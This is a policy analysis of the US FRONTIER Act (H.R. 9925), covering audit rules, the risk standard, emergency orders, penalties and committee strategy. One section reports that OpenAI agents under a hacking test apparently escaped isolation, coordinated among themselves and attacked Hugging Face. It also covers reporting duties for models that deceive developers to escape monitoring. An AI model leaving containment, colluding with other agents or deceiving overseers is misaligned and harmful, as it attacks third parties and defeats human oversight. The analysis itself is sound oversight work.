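The June draft gave auditors broad access but let developers impose "access limitations", although Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the auditors as having full access to company records, staff and systems. The July bill removes those words from the IVO section. A compliance auditor has weaker rights, because the developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

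The July bill is stricter than the June draft for the richest developers and for heavy spenders with little revenue, and looser for companies in between. For C, published reports and permanent duties probably outweigh the slower start. This assumes the Under Secretary issues licences promptly.

### The "acceptable levels" standard

IVOs would judge adequacy by whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Both versions define this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A developer would pass if the model's expected benefit exceeded the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause.

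Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and carries a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the developer passes. If spending another $200 million on security would cut the chance to 0.1 percent, it would reduce the expected loss by $9 billion. The definition still doesn't require that spending because the benefits already outweigh the risk, and read literally, it requires no safeguards for a sufficiently useful model.

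A modest model can fail the same test. If a research tool offers $5 million in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, its expected loss is $10 million. Because that exceeds the benefits, an IVO would have to find the tool's safeguards inadequate, even though the expected loss is a thousandth of the first model's.

The arithmetic also looks more precise than the estimates behind it. If assessors of the first model could only narrow the chance of disaster to between 0.1 and 10 percent, the expected loss would be between $1 billion and $100 billion. The $50 billion benefit falls inside that range, so the verdict would depend on which estimate the IVO chose. The definition also omits how to compare deaths with profits and how many years of benefits to count. Safety engineers have no special skill in forecasting a product's benefits, and the developer would supply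 much of the evidence.

Defenders of the standard can reply that a rule against all catastrophic risk would ban useful models, and that no one could verify a fixed limit such as one chance in a million. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they usually have clinical trials, and the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. An AI model could help design a pathogen that kills people who never used the model.

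A better standard would require any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, and would set an upper limit on risk regardless of the benefits. The Under Secretary could partly adopt this standard through the minimum requirements for assessments, but a developer could challenge rules that demanded more than the statutory definition.

### Independence, standards and the supply of auditors

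Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a reporter in September that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, according to Saxena. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to make audits reliable.

Under both versions, developers choose their own auditors and would normally pay them. An auditor who finds serious faults may lose that client and put off others. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment on this problem among industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some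 of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

The July bill forbids a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the audit's result. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules and requires applicants to show "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". An organization whose income comes from AI companies will find that hard to show. The bill also doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, although listed US companies must rotate the lead partner on their financial audits every five years.

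IVOs can lose their licences, and the Under Secretary can order a second assessment to check the first. These safeguards help, but mostly after an auditor has already been lenient. Assigning IVOs centrally and paying them from a common fund would do more to reduce the incentive for leniency. But central assignment would also let the administration send a hostile auditor to a company it disliked, so the assignment would need to be random.

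Fathom wants a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. Competition could lead them to develop better tests, but if developers choose their own verifiers, verifiers may also compete to be lenient. With only five very large developers, a verifier that worked for all of them would lose a fifth of its clients if it offended one.

Few organizations could carry out these assessments. The July bill lets IVOs subcontract specialized parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole. It also orders the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. A shortage of IVOs would delay assessments, but assessments might never happen if Congress waited for a mature market before creating demand for them.

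The verifiers also lack agreed methods. Under the June draft, developers had to draw on "national standards, international standards, and industry-recognized best practices". The July bill refers instead to "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", probably because the sponsors recognized that few standards exist yet. Each IVO must propose its own tests and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete.

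This is a reasonable way to start, because people can only learn which tests work by using them. But the Under Secretary may license an applicant only after finding every part of its plan "adequate to ensure" acceptable risk in the models it assesses. No current test can ensure that, so the Under Secretary might license nobody unless they read "ensure" loosely.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) ranks audits on four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The annual compliance audit is near the bottom. The IVO assessment is more demanding because it is continuous and covers models that a developer uses only internally. But an IVO gets access "upon request", so it would struggle to find a model that the developer had never mentioned.

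Legal immunity raises a similar question about incentives. If a model causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue the licensed IVO that assessed it, except for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. Even then, the victim needs clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the rules is not liable. A company that lost $1 billion in property could not sue the IVO even for willful misconduct. Few small organizations could get insurance against a disaster of that size without some protection, so immunity for ordinary mistakes is sensible, but immunity for deliberate misconduct that destroys property is hard to justify. Compliance auditors get no special protection, so they may charge more.

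The July bill improves the rules for revoking licences. Under the June draft, CAISI had to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk, with no exception for an IVO that had reported the failure. An honest auditor could have lost its business because a client ignored its advice. The July bill protects an IVO that identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, if the client's refusal to act caused the failure.

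The July bill makes the Under Secretary the new regulator but authorizes no money for the work, and it drops the June draft's funding for CAISI. The Under Secretary can charge large developers for the cost of registering them, but not for licensing IVOs or reading their reports. The bill also drops the June draft's promise to companies that gave CAISI information. This is an improvement, because the promise might have shielded those companies' audit reports.

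### What officials could do about a bad report

Suppose an IVO tells company C that thieves could steal its model and recommends stronger security. C has 14 days to describe what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate, and C must send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report.

C can reply that it will do nothing, because the July bill penalizes a developer for failing to respond but doesn't require it to adopt the recommendation. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, which might produce the same finding. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", and the Under Secretary might use those rules to compel C to act. But the phrase appears beside "loss of license", so it may refer only to mistakes by IVOs.

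The strongest power is the emergency order, which lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that reaches the same conclusion about a model with inadequate safeguards must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The June draft gave IVOs seven days to make a referral, which went to the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general. It required a referral only when a violation of the audit rules caused the danger, so an IVO might not have had to refer a dangerous model whose developer had followed those rules.

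The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the notice in an urgent case. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

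A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, but courts can suspend a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days on weak evidence. The sponsors presumably accepted this because a court case could take longer than an emergency allows.

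On an ordinary understanding of "imminent", C's security problem might never qualify until thieves had already broken in, and the government would have to rely on publicity for months. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A Secretary could argue that such a risk is "present" as soon as the model exists, even if the harm is years away. That reading would turn an emergency power into a general power to suspend frontier models.

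Neither reading is satisfactory. Congress could define imminence by when the harm is likely to occur and add a milder power for less urgent cases. For example, the Under Secretary could order a developer either to follow an IVO's recommendation within 60 days or to explain to an independent panel why it should not.

The emergency section would also bar federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through its own procedure. A president who wanted to avoid that procedure might give a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets from a foreign rival.

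### What the penalties would cost

If C refused for 30 days to let its IVO examine a system, the maximum fine at $1 million a day would be $30 million, or 0.5 percent of C's annual revenue. If C also failed to file a required response during those 30 days, the maximum would double. C might still choose to pay the fine if an honest report would delay a profitable release, although a court could also order C to allow the examination.

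The same daily rate would be severe for B. If B went 30 days without hiring a compliance auditor, the maximum fine would again be $30 million, half its annual revenue. A fine set as a share of revenue would treat the two companies more evenly, but it would do little to a laboratory with investors and no sales. Congress could set the maximum at the daily rate or the share of revenue, whichever was higher.

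Violating an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day. Thirty days would cost C as much as $300 million, or 5 percent of its annual revenue, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. At the low end, a large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, or $300,000 for the month.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated separately in August and concluded that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that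 about 700 had joined the attack.

Erin Houchin's remark about an escaped AI system shows that the sponsors knew of the incident when they introduced their bill on 23 July, but the main provisions were written too early to be a response to it. The summary from Lori Trahan's office describes the emergency orders and the 72-hour referral, and its file name is dated 21 July, one day after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement that the sponsors introduced the bill on Tuesday, which was 21 July. That may be a mistake, or the sponsors may have planned to introduce it that day.

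The emergency section is about 16 pages long and has detailed rules on hearings and appeals, so attorneys could hardly have written it in a day. The June restriction of an Anthropic model remains a more likely cause.

Staff could have made small edits quickly, such as shortening the referral period from seven days to 72 hours or adding the sentence that applies IVO assessments to a developer's internal use of its models. But the June draft already covered internal use, and it required frameworks to explain how developers would manage a model that evaded oversight. The July bill drops that requirement. Drafters responding to the intrusion would more likely have strengthened it.

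The July bill also adds a new kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. California's SB 53 used almost the same words in 2025, so the addition is not necessarily a response to the July events.

The two versions would have set different deadlines for reporting the intrusion. Both make "loss of control" reportable, and an incident in which agents leave a test environment and attack another company fits the ordinary meaning of that term. If OpenAI knew enough on 20 July to trigger the requirement, the July bill's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 23 July, while the June draft would have allowed until 4 August. Neither version would necessarily have prevented the attack.

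It is less clear whether the Secretary could have issued an emergency order. The listed conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the Secretary would also have needed to show a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. An IVO might have helped more at an earlier stage by testing whether the isolation worked, whereas a compliance auditor might only have confirmed that the developer had set up the isolation its framework described.

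The incident mainly strengthened the case for passing the bill. One endorser quoted by Capitol Releases wrote that, "after the past few weeks", third-party evaluation looked like a good way to learn about companies' internal deployments. Capitol Releases also reproduced a later statement in which Trahan said Congress needed to act "before the next major incident".

### Who influenced the audit changes

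The compliance-audit section appears to draw on state bills. Besides the language from California, much of it resembles an early version of New York's RAISE bill, including the rule that developers keep each full report for as long as a model is in use plus five years. New York's legislators dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill. Obernolte and Trahan's staff may have taken the wording from that early version or from a later bill that copied it.

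Trahan credited one group by name, Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the June draft and later endorsed the July bill. She said in Capitol Releases that her side had "worked with them to address their concerns". This is better evidence than general thanks to experts, but it doesn't connect the group to any particular audit clause.

Bullock complained that developers could ignore an auditor's findings, and the July bill only partly addresses this. Publication makes it more embarrassing to ignore an auditor, and an emergency order could follow in an extreme case, but developers still have no clear duty to act on the advice. Bullock's influence on this point was therefore limited at most.

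Industry pressure, such as NetChoice's objection to the June audits, could explain why companies like D no longer need an IVO. But the sponsors also increased the burden on companies like B, and the shortage of qualified verifiers gave them their own reason to start with the richest developers. A safety group had complained to Roll Call in June that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The emergency orders address that kind of complaint, but such a general criticism is weak evidence that the group influenced the revision.

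The new protection for IVOs whose clients ignore them is the change most likely to have come from a specialist, because someone planning to apply for a licence would have noticed at once that it was missing. Fathom or a prospective verifier may have raised the gap privately, but a careful lawyer on the sponsors' staff could also have found it.

Press coverage of Trahan's November outline has focused on preemption, and the July bill still has the latest published statutory text on audits. But the outline's federal floor would also affect who gets audited. If Illinois could keep its audit requirement where it was stricter than the federal one, a company like D might face state audit duties that the July bill could block.

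## Introducing the bill and moving it through committees

The copy of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives) on Trahan's website still has blanks for the bill number and the committee. Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July, and after that neither he nor Trahan could edit the text directly.

The House allows only one sponsor per bill, so Jay Obernolte is the formal sponsor of H.R. 9925 and Trahan is one of five co-sponsors, even though they wrote it together. Co-sponsoring a bill commits a member to little. Suhas Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" in the announcement from Obernolte's office, and a month later he was working on changes to it. The list of co-sponsors mainly shows a committee chair how much support a bill has and from which party.

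After introduction, members can amend particular lines of a bill. They can also offer an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces the whole text but keeps the bill number, or introduce a new bill and start again. A committee only recommends its amendments, which take effect if the full House adopts them.

### How the House assigns a bill to committees

House rules divide subjects among 20 standing committees. The primary committee for H.R. 9925 is Energy and Commerce, whose subjects include "interstate and foreign commerce generally". The bill's official title refers to overseeing frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". Drafters often choose such phrases to get a bill sent to a particular committee, although this one also refers to Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce. Energy and Commerce suited the sponsors, since four of the six, including Obernolte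 and Trahan, sit on it.

The bill also went to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees federal technical standards. According to the bill's record at the U.S. House of Representatives, the committee has it "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker", so there was no deadline at first. If Energy and Commerce approved the bill, the Speaker could give the Science Committee, for example, 30 days to act and take the bill away if it did nothing. Each committee may consider only the provisions within its own jurisdiction.

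Saxena reported that the June draft could have gone to as many as eight committees. If each committee independently had an 80 percent chance of finishing in time, a bill sent to two committees would have a 64 percent chance of getting through both, and a bill sent to eight would have a 17 percent chance of getting through them all. The real odds are better because the Speaker can set deadlines for the additional committees and their chairs can give up their turn by letter. But a chair who does so may want something in return, such as a change to the text.

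Chairs also protect their jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea.

The choice of committee can also affect which department gets new powers. On the day Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill is before the Homeland Security Committee and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. H.R. 9925 would give a similar power to the Commerce Department. If both became law, the two departments could give a company conflicting orders about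 the same model.

Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, chairs Energy and Commerce and decides which bills it takes up. A majority of members can force a committee to meet, but they almost never do this to a chair of their own party. *The House Committee on Energy and Commerce Advances 17 Bills* lists the bills the committee approved at a summer markup and the vote on each. Several dealt with electricity costs, including one on what AI data centers cost families, which passed 44–0. Others covered pipelines, illegal drugs and health-care prices. One passed by only 24–21, so Guthrie was willing to schedule a close vote. H.R. 9925 had to compete with these subjects for the committee's time.

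### Where the parts of the June draft went

Lawmakers began dividing the June draft well before July. Policy Soup's *H.R. 9363 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) shows that a separate bill on CAISI, the federal AI testing center, was before the House by 18 June, two weeks after the draft appeared. More than 130 organizations sent Congress their letter against the draft that same day, so the letter can't have prompted the separate bill.

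The word "split" is also slightly misleading, because some of the bills were older than the June draft. The House numbers its bills in order of introduction, and at least four of the AI bills that the Science Committee later approved have lower numbers than H.R. 8516, which dates from 27 April. The draft had gathered existing proposals into one text, and the committee went back to the separate bills.

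The table matches the main parts of the draft with the closest separate bills by subject. Their wording may differ.

| Part of the June draft | Closest separate bill | House committee | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier duties, audits and preemption | H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | Energy and Commerce; Science | Referred on 23 July |
| CAISI | H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Science | Approved 29–0 |
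| Whistleblower protection | H.R. 3460, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Education and Workforce | No markup by 26 November |
| AI education and training | H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act; H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act | Science | Approved 33–0 and 34–1 |
| Layoff notices and job forecasts | None in the Science package | Probably Education and Workforce | Not part of the June markup |
| Sharing information on cyber threats | None in the Science package | Probably Homeland Security | Not part of the June markup |
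| Computing power and data for researchers | H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act | Science | Approved 29–0 |
| Study of liquid cooling for data centers | Amendment to H.R. 9372, on data-center energy | Science | Bill approved 34–1 |

Committee boundaries may explain why the July bill has no whistleblower section. Obernolte's own whistleblower bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025 and had still not had a markup in late November. Adding the same protection to H.R. 9925 would probably have brought in that committee as a third, and waiting for its chair could take months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, called the omission odd and suggested restoring the June wording in "a four-line amendment", but even an amendment that short could cause this delay. The sponsors have not given this as their reason, and they may have dropped the section for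 another reason, such as opposition from employers.

### The Science Committee's ten bills

Obernolte told a conference in September that the House Science Committee had approved eleven bills in July. The committee's own records list ten, and its majority and its Democrats, in *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, list the same ten. Mondaq dates the markup to 25 June. Obernolte may have been counting H.R. 9925 as the eleventh, or the committee may have approved another bill later.

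Eight of the ten bills passed unanimously, and the other two each had one vote against. They were easy to support because, as the committee describes them, none would require an AI company to do anything. They would fund research and teaching, or tell federal agencies to write voluntary guidelines. H.R. 9333, for example, would set up a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems. By contrast, H.R. 9925 would require developers to report serious incidents and would fine those that didn't.

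The committee still changed nine of the ten texts. It adopted substitutes for eight bills, all of which the record describes as making technical changes, and 11 other amendments. Democrats, who were in the minority, wrote nine of the 11. Bill Foster of Illinois added work on standards for AI agents to the CAISI bill, and George Whitesides of California gave CAISI the job of tracking how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. The committee voted down only two amendments, one of which would have allowed up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, found it "troubling" that Republicans opposed such ideas, according to her office.

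Members withdrew another nine amendments. A member who expects an amendment to fail, or thinks it might split the bill's supporters, can explain it, withdraw it and keep negotiating. Obernolte did this with two provisions from his own June draft, one authorizing $100 million for CAISI and the other letting it hire enough technical experts. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee put off possible changes to the center's funding. The unanimous vote therefore left open how much money CAISI should get.

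The markup also showed that opponents of the draft as a whole could support parts of it. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina co-chairs the Democratic commission that rejected the June draft the day it appeared. Three weeks later, the committee approved her bill on detecting and labeling AI-generated content, along with four amendments she had offered. One amendment added to the CAISI bill research on how to explain and interpret AI models. Her office presented the results as progress on frontier safety in *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). She could support this work without accepting any preemption of state law.

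### Whether to split or package

Splitting the draft probably helped the easy parts get through committee. The Science Committee approved the CAISI bill a week after it was introduced. The American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, which Obernolte and Lieu introduced in April, combined more than 20 earlier proposals and still had not had a markup by late November. The comparison isn't a fair test of packaging, because some of those proposals may have been unpopular for other reasons. But it fits the expectation that one chair can act faster on a small bill than several chairs can on a large one.

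Committee approval is only an early step, though. In September 2024, the same committee approved nine AI bills, including earlier versions of the CREATE AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act (Axios, 2024). Both had to start again in the next Congress. None of the bills from the June 2026 markup had reached the House floor by mid-September either.

Packaging is meant to give people who want one part of a bill a reason to push for all of it. Once the CREATE AI Act can pass by itself, its supporters no longer have that reason to help H.R. 9925. The split therefore weakened the sponsors' bargaining position on the part of the draft that would do most to regulate frontier developers.

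But packaging can also hurt the popular parts if members reject them along with the limits on state AI laws. Lofgren said in June that she hoped the House would take up the ten bills before the Congress ends. Supporters like her could reasonably object to risking bills that had passed 29–0 for the sake of one that hadn't yet had a hearing.

In September, according to Saxena, Obernolte planned to hold a hearing on H.R. 9925 in November and then merge it with the other bills in time for a single House vote in December. Each committee would deal only with its own subject, and the popular research bills could still help the frontier rules pass the final vote. House leaders could combine the bills by putting the committees' texts into one of them or by having a member introduce a new bill.

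Under the plan, the disputed bill would have reached the floor after a single hearing, although the committees had worked through the easy bills in detail. More time alone would not have fixed this weakness. The combined bill would also have needed some rewriting. In the June draft, CAISI licensed auditors. The July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary, while H.R. 9363 separately writes CAISI into law. Congress would have had to decide which office tests models and which receives confidential information from companies.

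### What happened to the November hearing

Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Subramanyam was calling on 24 August for a markup in September. By 17 September the timetable had slipped, and Obernolte, who described "a frustratingly slow process", was hoping only for a hearing in November. On 16 September, 107 Democrats, including Sam Liccardo, had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the planned recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, but Congress left for the election campaign.

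The hearing apparently didn't take place in November. Broadband Breakfast described the bill's status on 26 November, and Lau and colleagues did so on 1 December. Both describe Trahan's attempt to revise the text, but neither mentions a markup, a combined package or a hearing, though a hearing would have been important news. The plan depended on Obernolte and Trahan agreeing on one frontier bill, and by then they no longer agreed.

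The bill could still advance after missing one hearing, because a committee can mark up a bill without one. But the missed hearing removed a chance to test the text in public. Members could have asked likely auditors how many assessments they could carry out each year, and asked state officials whether the July clause would leave their existing frontier laws in force. Companies that had left public criticism to their trade groups might have had to answer questions themselves.

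Guthrie's committee has used hearings in this way before. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing*, Guthrie said that the committee had held 18 hearings with 81 witnesses on permits for energy and building projects. The committee used that work to write its own bill, but in December Congress passed the permitting bill that the Senate had negotiated, which shows that a long record of hearings can improve a bill without determining which version becomes law.

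### What a committee could still change

A markup could still have changed almost any part of H.R. 9925. Subramanyam wanted explicit rules on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. He said in August that the bill assumed developers would contain their models, and that the Hugging Face intrusion showed the need to spell this out. But he doesn't sit on Energy and Commerce, so he would have needed a member of that committee, such as Trahan or Scott Peters, to offer the amendment. He could offer one himself on the Science Committee, but only to the parts of the bill within its jurisdiction.

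Other flaws in the bill would have taken less text to fix. The Canary Institute pointed out that nothing in the bill ties its limits on state law to its transparency duties. If a court struck down those duties, the limits could remain, leaving a company free of both the federal duties and the state ones. One sentence in a committee amendment could end the preemption if the federal duties were struck down.

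A substitute can go much further and even change a bill's subject. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) replaced the whole text of a House bill on taxing damages for sexual acts with the rules on permits. In House committees, however, amendments must stay on the subject of the bill. A substitute for H.R. 9925 could rewrite the bill's preemption clause and audit provisions, but a member could object if the substitute also contained the CREATE AI Act.

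Trahan's revision is well within that limit. It would turn the federal ceiling into a floor. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, it would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She could offer the revision as a substitute if Guthrie scheduled a markup. But she would probably lose the vote, because Republicans hold the majority on his committee until January and Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

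If she goes ahead without him, she will more likely introduce her own bill. It would get a new number and referral, and the four other July co-sponsors would have to decide again whether to sign on. She would lose little by starting over now, because H.R. 9925 lapses in January anyway and a Democrat will then decide what Energy and Commerce takes up.

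## Finding a vehicle, the votes and the time

Committees stop most bills, but a bill can become law without its committee approving it. House leaders can bring it straight to the floor, a majority of members can force a vote, or negotiators can copy its text into a larger bill that Congress has to pass. A proposal's vehicle is the bill that carries it to a vote. The thresholds below assume that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote.

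| Route | What it takes | A test case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House special rule | 218 votes | Permitting bill, December 2026 | Rule adopted 213–210, bill passed 249–176 |
| Suspension of the rules | 290 votes | TAKE IT DOWN Act, April 2025 | Passed 409–2 |
| Discharge petition | 218 signatures, then 218 votes | Epstein Files Transparency Act, November 2025 | Became law |
| Senate unanimous consent | No objection | TAKE IT DOWN Act, February 2025 | Passed |
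| Senate cloture | 60 votes | Defence bill, July 2026 | Failed 50–46 |
| Budget reconciliation | 218 House votes and 51 in the Senate, or 50 plus the Vice President | Moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Removed 99–1 |
| Attachment to a must-pass bill | The negotiators' consent and the larger bill's own votes | National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | Became law |

### Getting a vote in the House

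A special rule needs only a majority, but members vote on it before they vote on the bill, and the minority party rarely supports it. Lott (2026) reports in *Trump Gets His Permitting Overhaul As 46 Democrats Cross Over* that the rule for the permitting bill passed by three votes and the bill itself by 73. If two supporters of the rule had switched sides, it would have failed, and the House could not have voted on the bill under those terms. A frontier bill with broad support could fail this way if a few Republicans objected to it and Democrats opposed the rule out of habit.

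The rule also blocked amendments. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to limit how the permitting law could be used to seize private property. He could not get a vote on his amendment and opposed the bill. Leaders often accept such losses because a popular amendment can undo an agreement with the Senate.

Suspension of the rules avoids the separate vote on a rule but requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting. The permitting bill received 249 of 425 votes, 35 short of the 284 it would have needed under suspension. If all 435 members voted, a frontier AI bill with 218 supporters in one party would still need 72 from the other.

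Leaders mostly use suspension for bills they expect to pass easily. *Suspension of the Rules*, a Congressional Research Service study (Hudiburg 2025), found that the House adopted nearly every suspension motion in 2021 and 2022, after an average of less than 11 minutes on each. The Senate then passed only 175 of the 607 House bills that had started under suspension, or 29 percent. The research and education bills that the Science Committee approved almost unanimously would suit this procedure, but even a lopsided House vote would not get them through the Senate.

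Leaders control both routes. In mid-September 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that the House was about to vote on protecting residents from data centers' costs, but that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. Two weeks later, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

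House members can get around their leaders with a discharge petition. Once a committee has held a bill for 30 legislative days (mostly days when the House meets), any member can file a petition to remove the bill from the committee. If 218 members sign, the House can vote. The Fulcrum notes that signatures are public, so a majority-party member who signs openly defies the Speaker.

These petitions used to fail almost always. Don Wolfensberger cites Congressional Research Service figures showing that members filed 563 between 1931 and 2002, and the House adopted only 26. They have done much better in the current Congress, where the majority is narrow. In May 2026 a petition on union negotiations became the eighth to reach 218 signatures, according to Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026). It took a month and needed only seven Republicans to join 211 Democrats.

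But the Senate can ignore a bill that members have forced through the House. By June the House had passed six measures after discharge petitions, but only one had become law, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership*. That law was the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which ordered the Justice Department to release its records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

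Petitioners often target a special rule, which is a resolution for debating a bill, instead of the bill itself. In the Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 24* (2026), for example, Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, asks the House to take a resolution for debating H.R. 7007 away from the Rules Committee. This approach lets the petition's author set the terms of debate and usually provide for new text on the same subject. Trahan could in theory use it to bring her November version to the floor without the Energy and Commerce chair's consent.

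She would have little time. After the last signature, the motion must wait seven legislative days. A signer then announces that they will call it up, and the Speaker must schedule it within two more legislative days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House*. If a petition reached 218 signatures on Monday 7 December and the House met every weekday, the vote would come around 18 December. The House cannot take up a discharge motion in the last six days of a session.

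Finding 218 signers might be harder still. H.R. 9925 had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, or 12 public supporters counting Obernolte. Any of them who prefer the July preemption clause might not sign for the November one.

### Getting a vote in the Senate

The permitting bill shows what a contested bill needs in the Senate. The leaders of both parties on two Senate committees wrote it together. Neenan (2026) reported in *New Senate Permitting Bill Amendment Would Speed Some Federally Funded Broadband Projects* that they added language before the first vote to win over environmental groups and tribal organizations. Senators voted 73–25 to advance the bill on 9 November and passed it 62–33 ten days later.

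Even a bill that Congress passes every year can fail to get the 60 Senate votes needed for cloture. On 14 July, senators voted 50–46 to begin debating the annual defence bill, ten votes too few, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). By mid-November, the Senate had still not taken up the bill.

From January, Democrats and their allies will hold 56 Senate seats. If they stay united, they will need four Republicans to end debate on a frontier AI bill. They could change the rules to avoid this, but both parties have so far kept the 60-vote threshold for ordinary legislation.

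### The moratorium and the limits of reconciliation

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass some tax and spending bills by simple majority, because federal law limits debate on them to 20 hours. Both chambers must first adopt the same budget resolution, which tells particular committees how much to change spending or revenue. Under the Byrd rule, senators can then challenge provisions that do not change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to their policy. The Senate parliamentarian advises on each challenge, and senators need 60 votes to keep a provision that breaks the rule.

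In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee tried this route. They added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a reconciliation bill on taxes and spending. The House passed the bill by 215–214. Few Republicans were likely to defeat their party's main bill of the year over one clause about AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

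A plain ban on state laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget, so it would probably have broken the Byrd rule. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned it into a condition on federal broadband grants. After the parliamentarian raised concerns that the condition might affect an existing $42 billion program, he tied the condition to a new $500 million fund instead.

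This made the moratorium, which had begun as a national ban, much weaker. The new fund averaged $10 million a state, and a state that valued its AI laws more than that could refuse the money, although opponents warned that the wording still put older grants at risk.

Cruz also needed votes. On 29 June he agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and on copying people's voices or likenesses. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. She abandoned the deal the next day because she thought it could still let technology companies exploit children and artists. She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99–1 on 1 July, Broadband Breakfast reported.

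That count exaggerates the opposition. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them. Once the amendment was certain to pass, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to vote to keep a provision that many officials in their own states disliked, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

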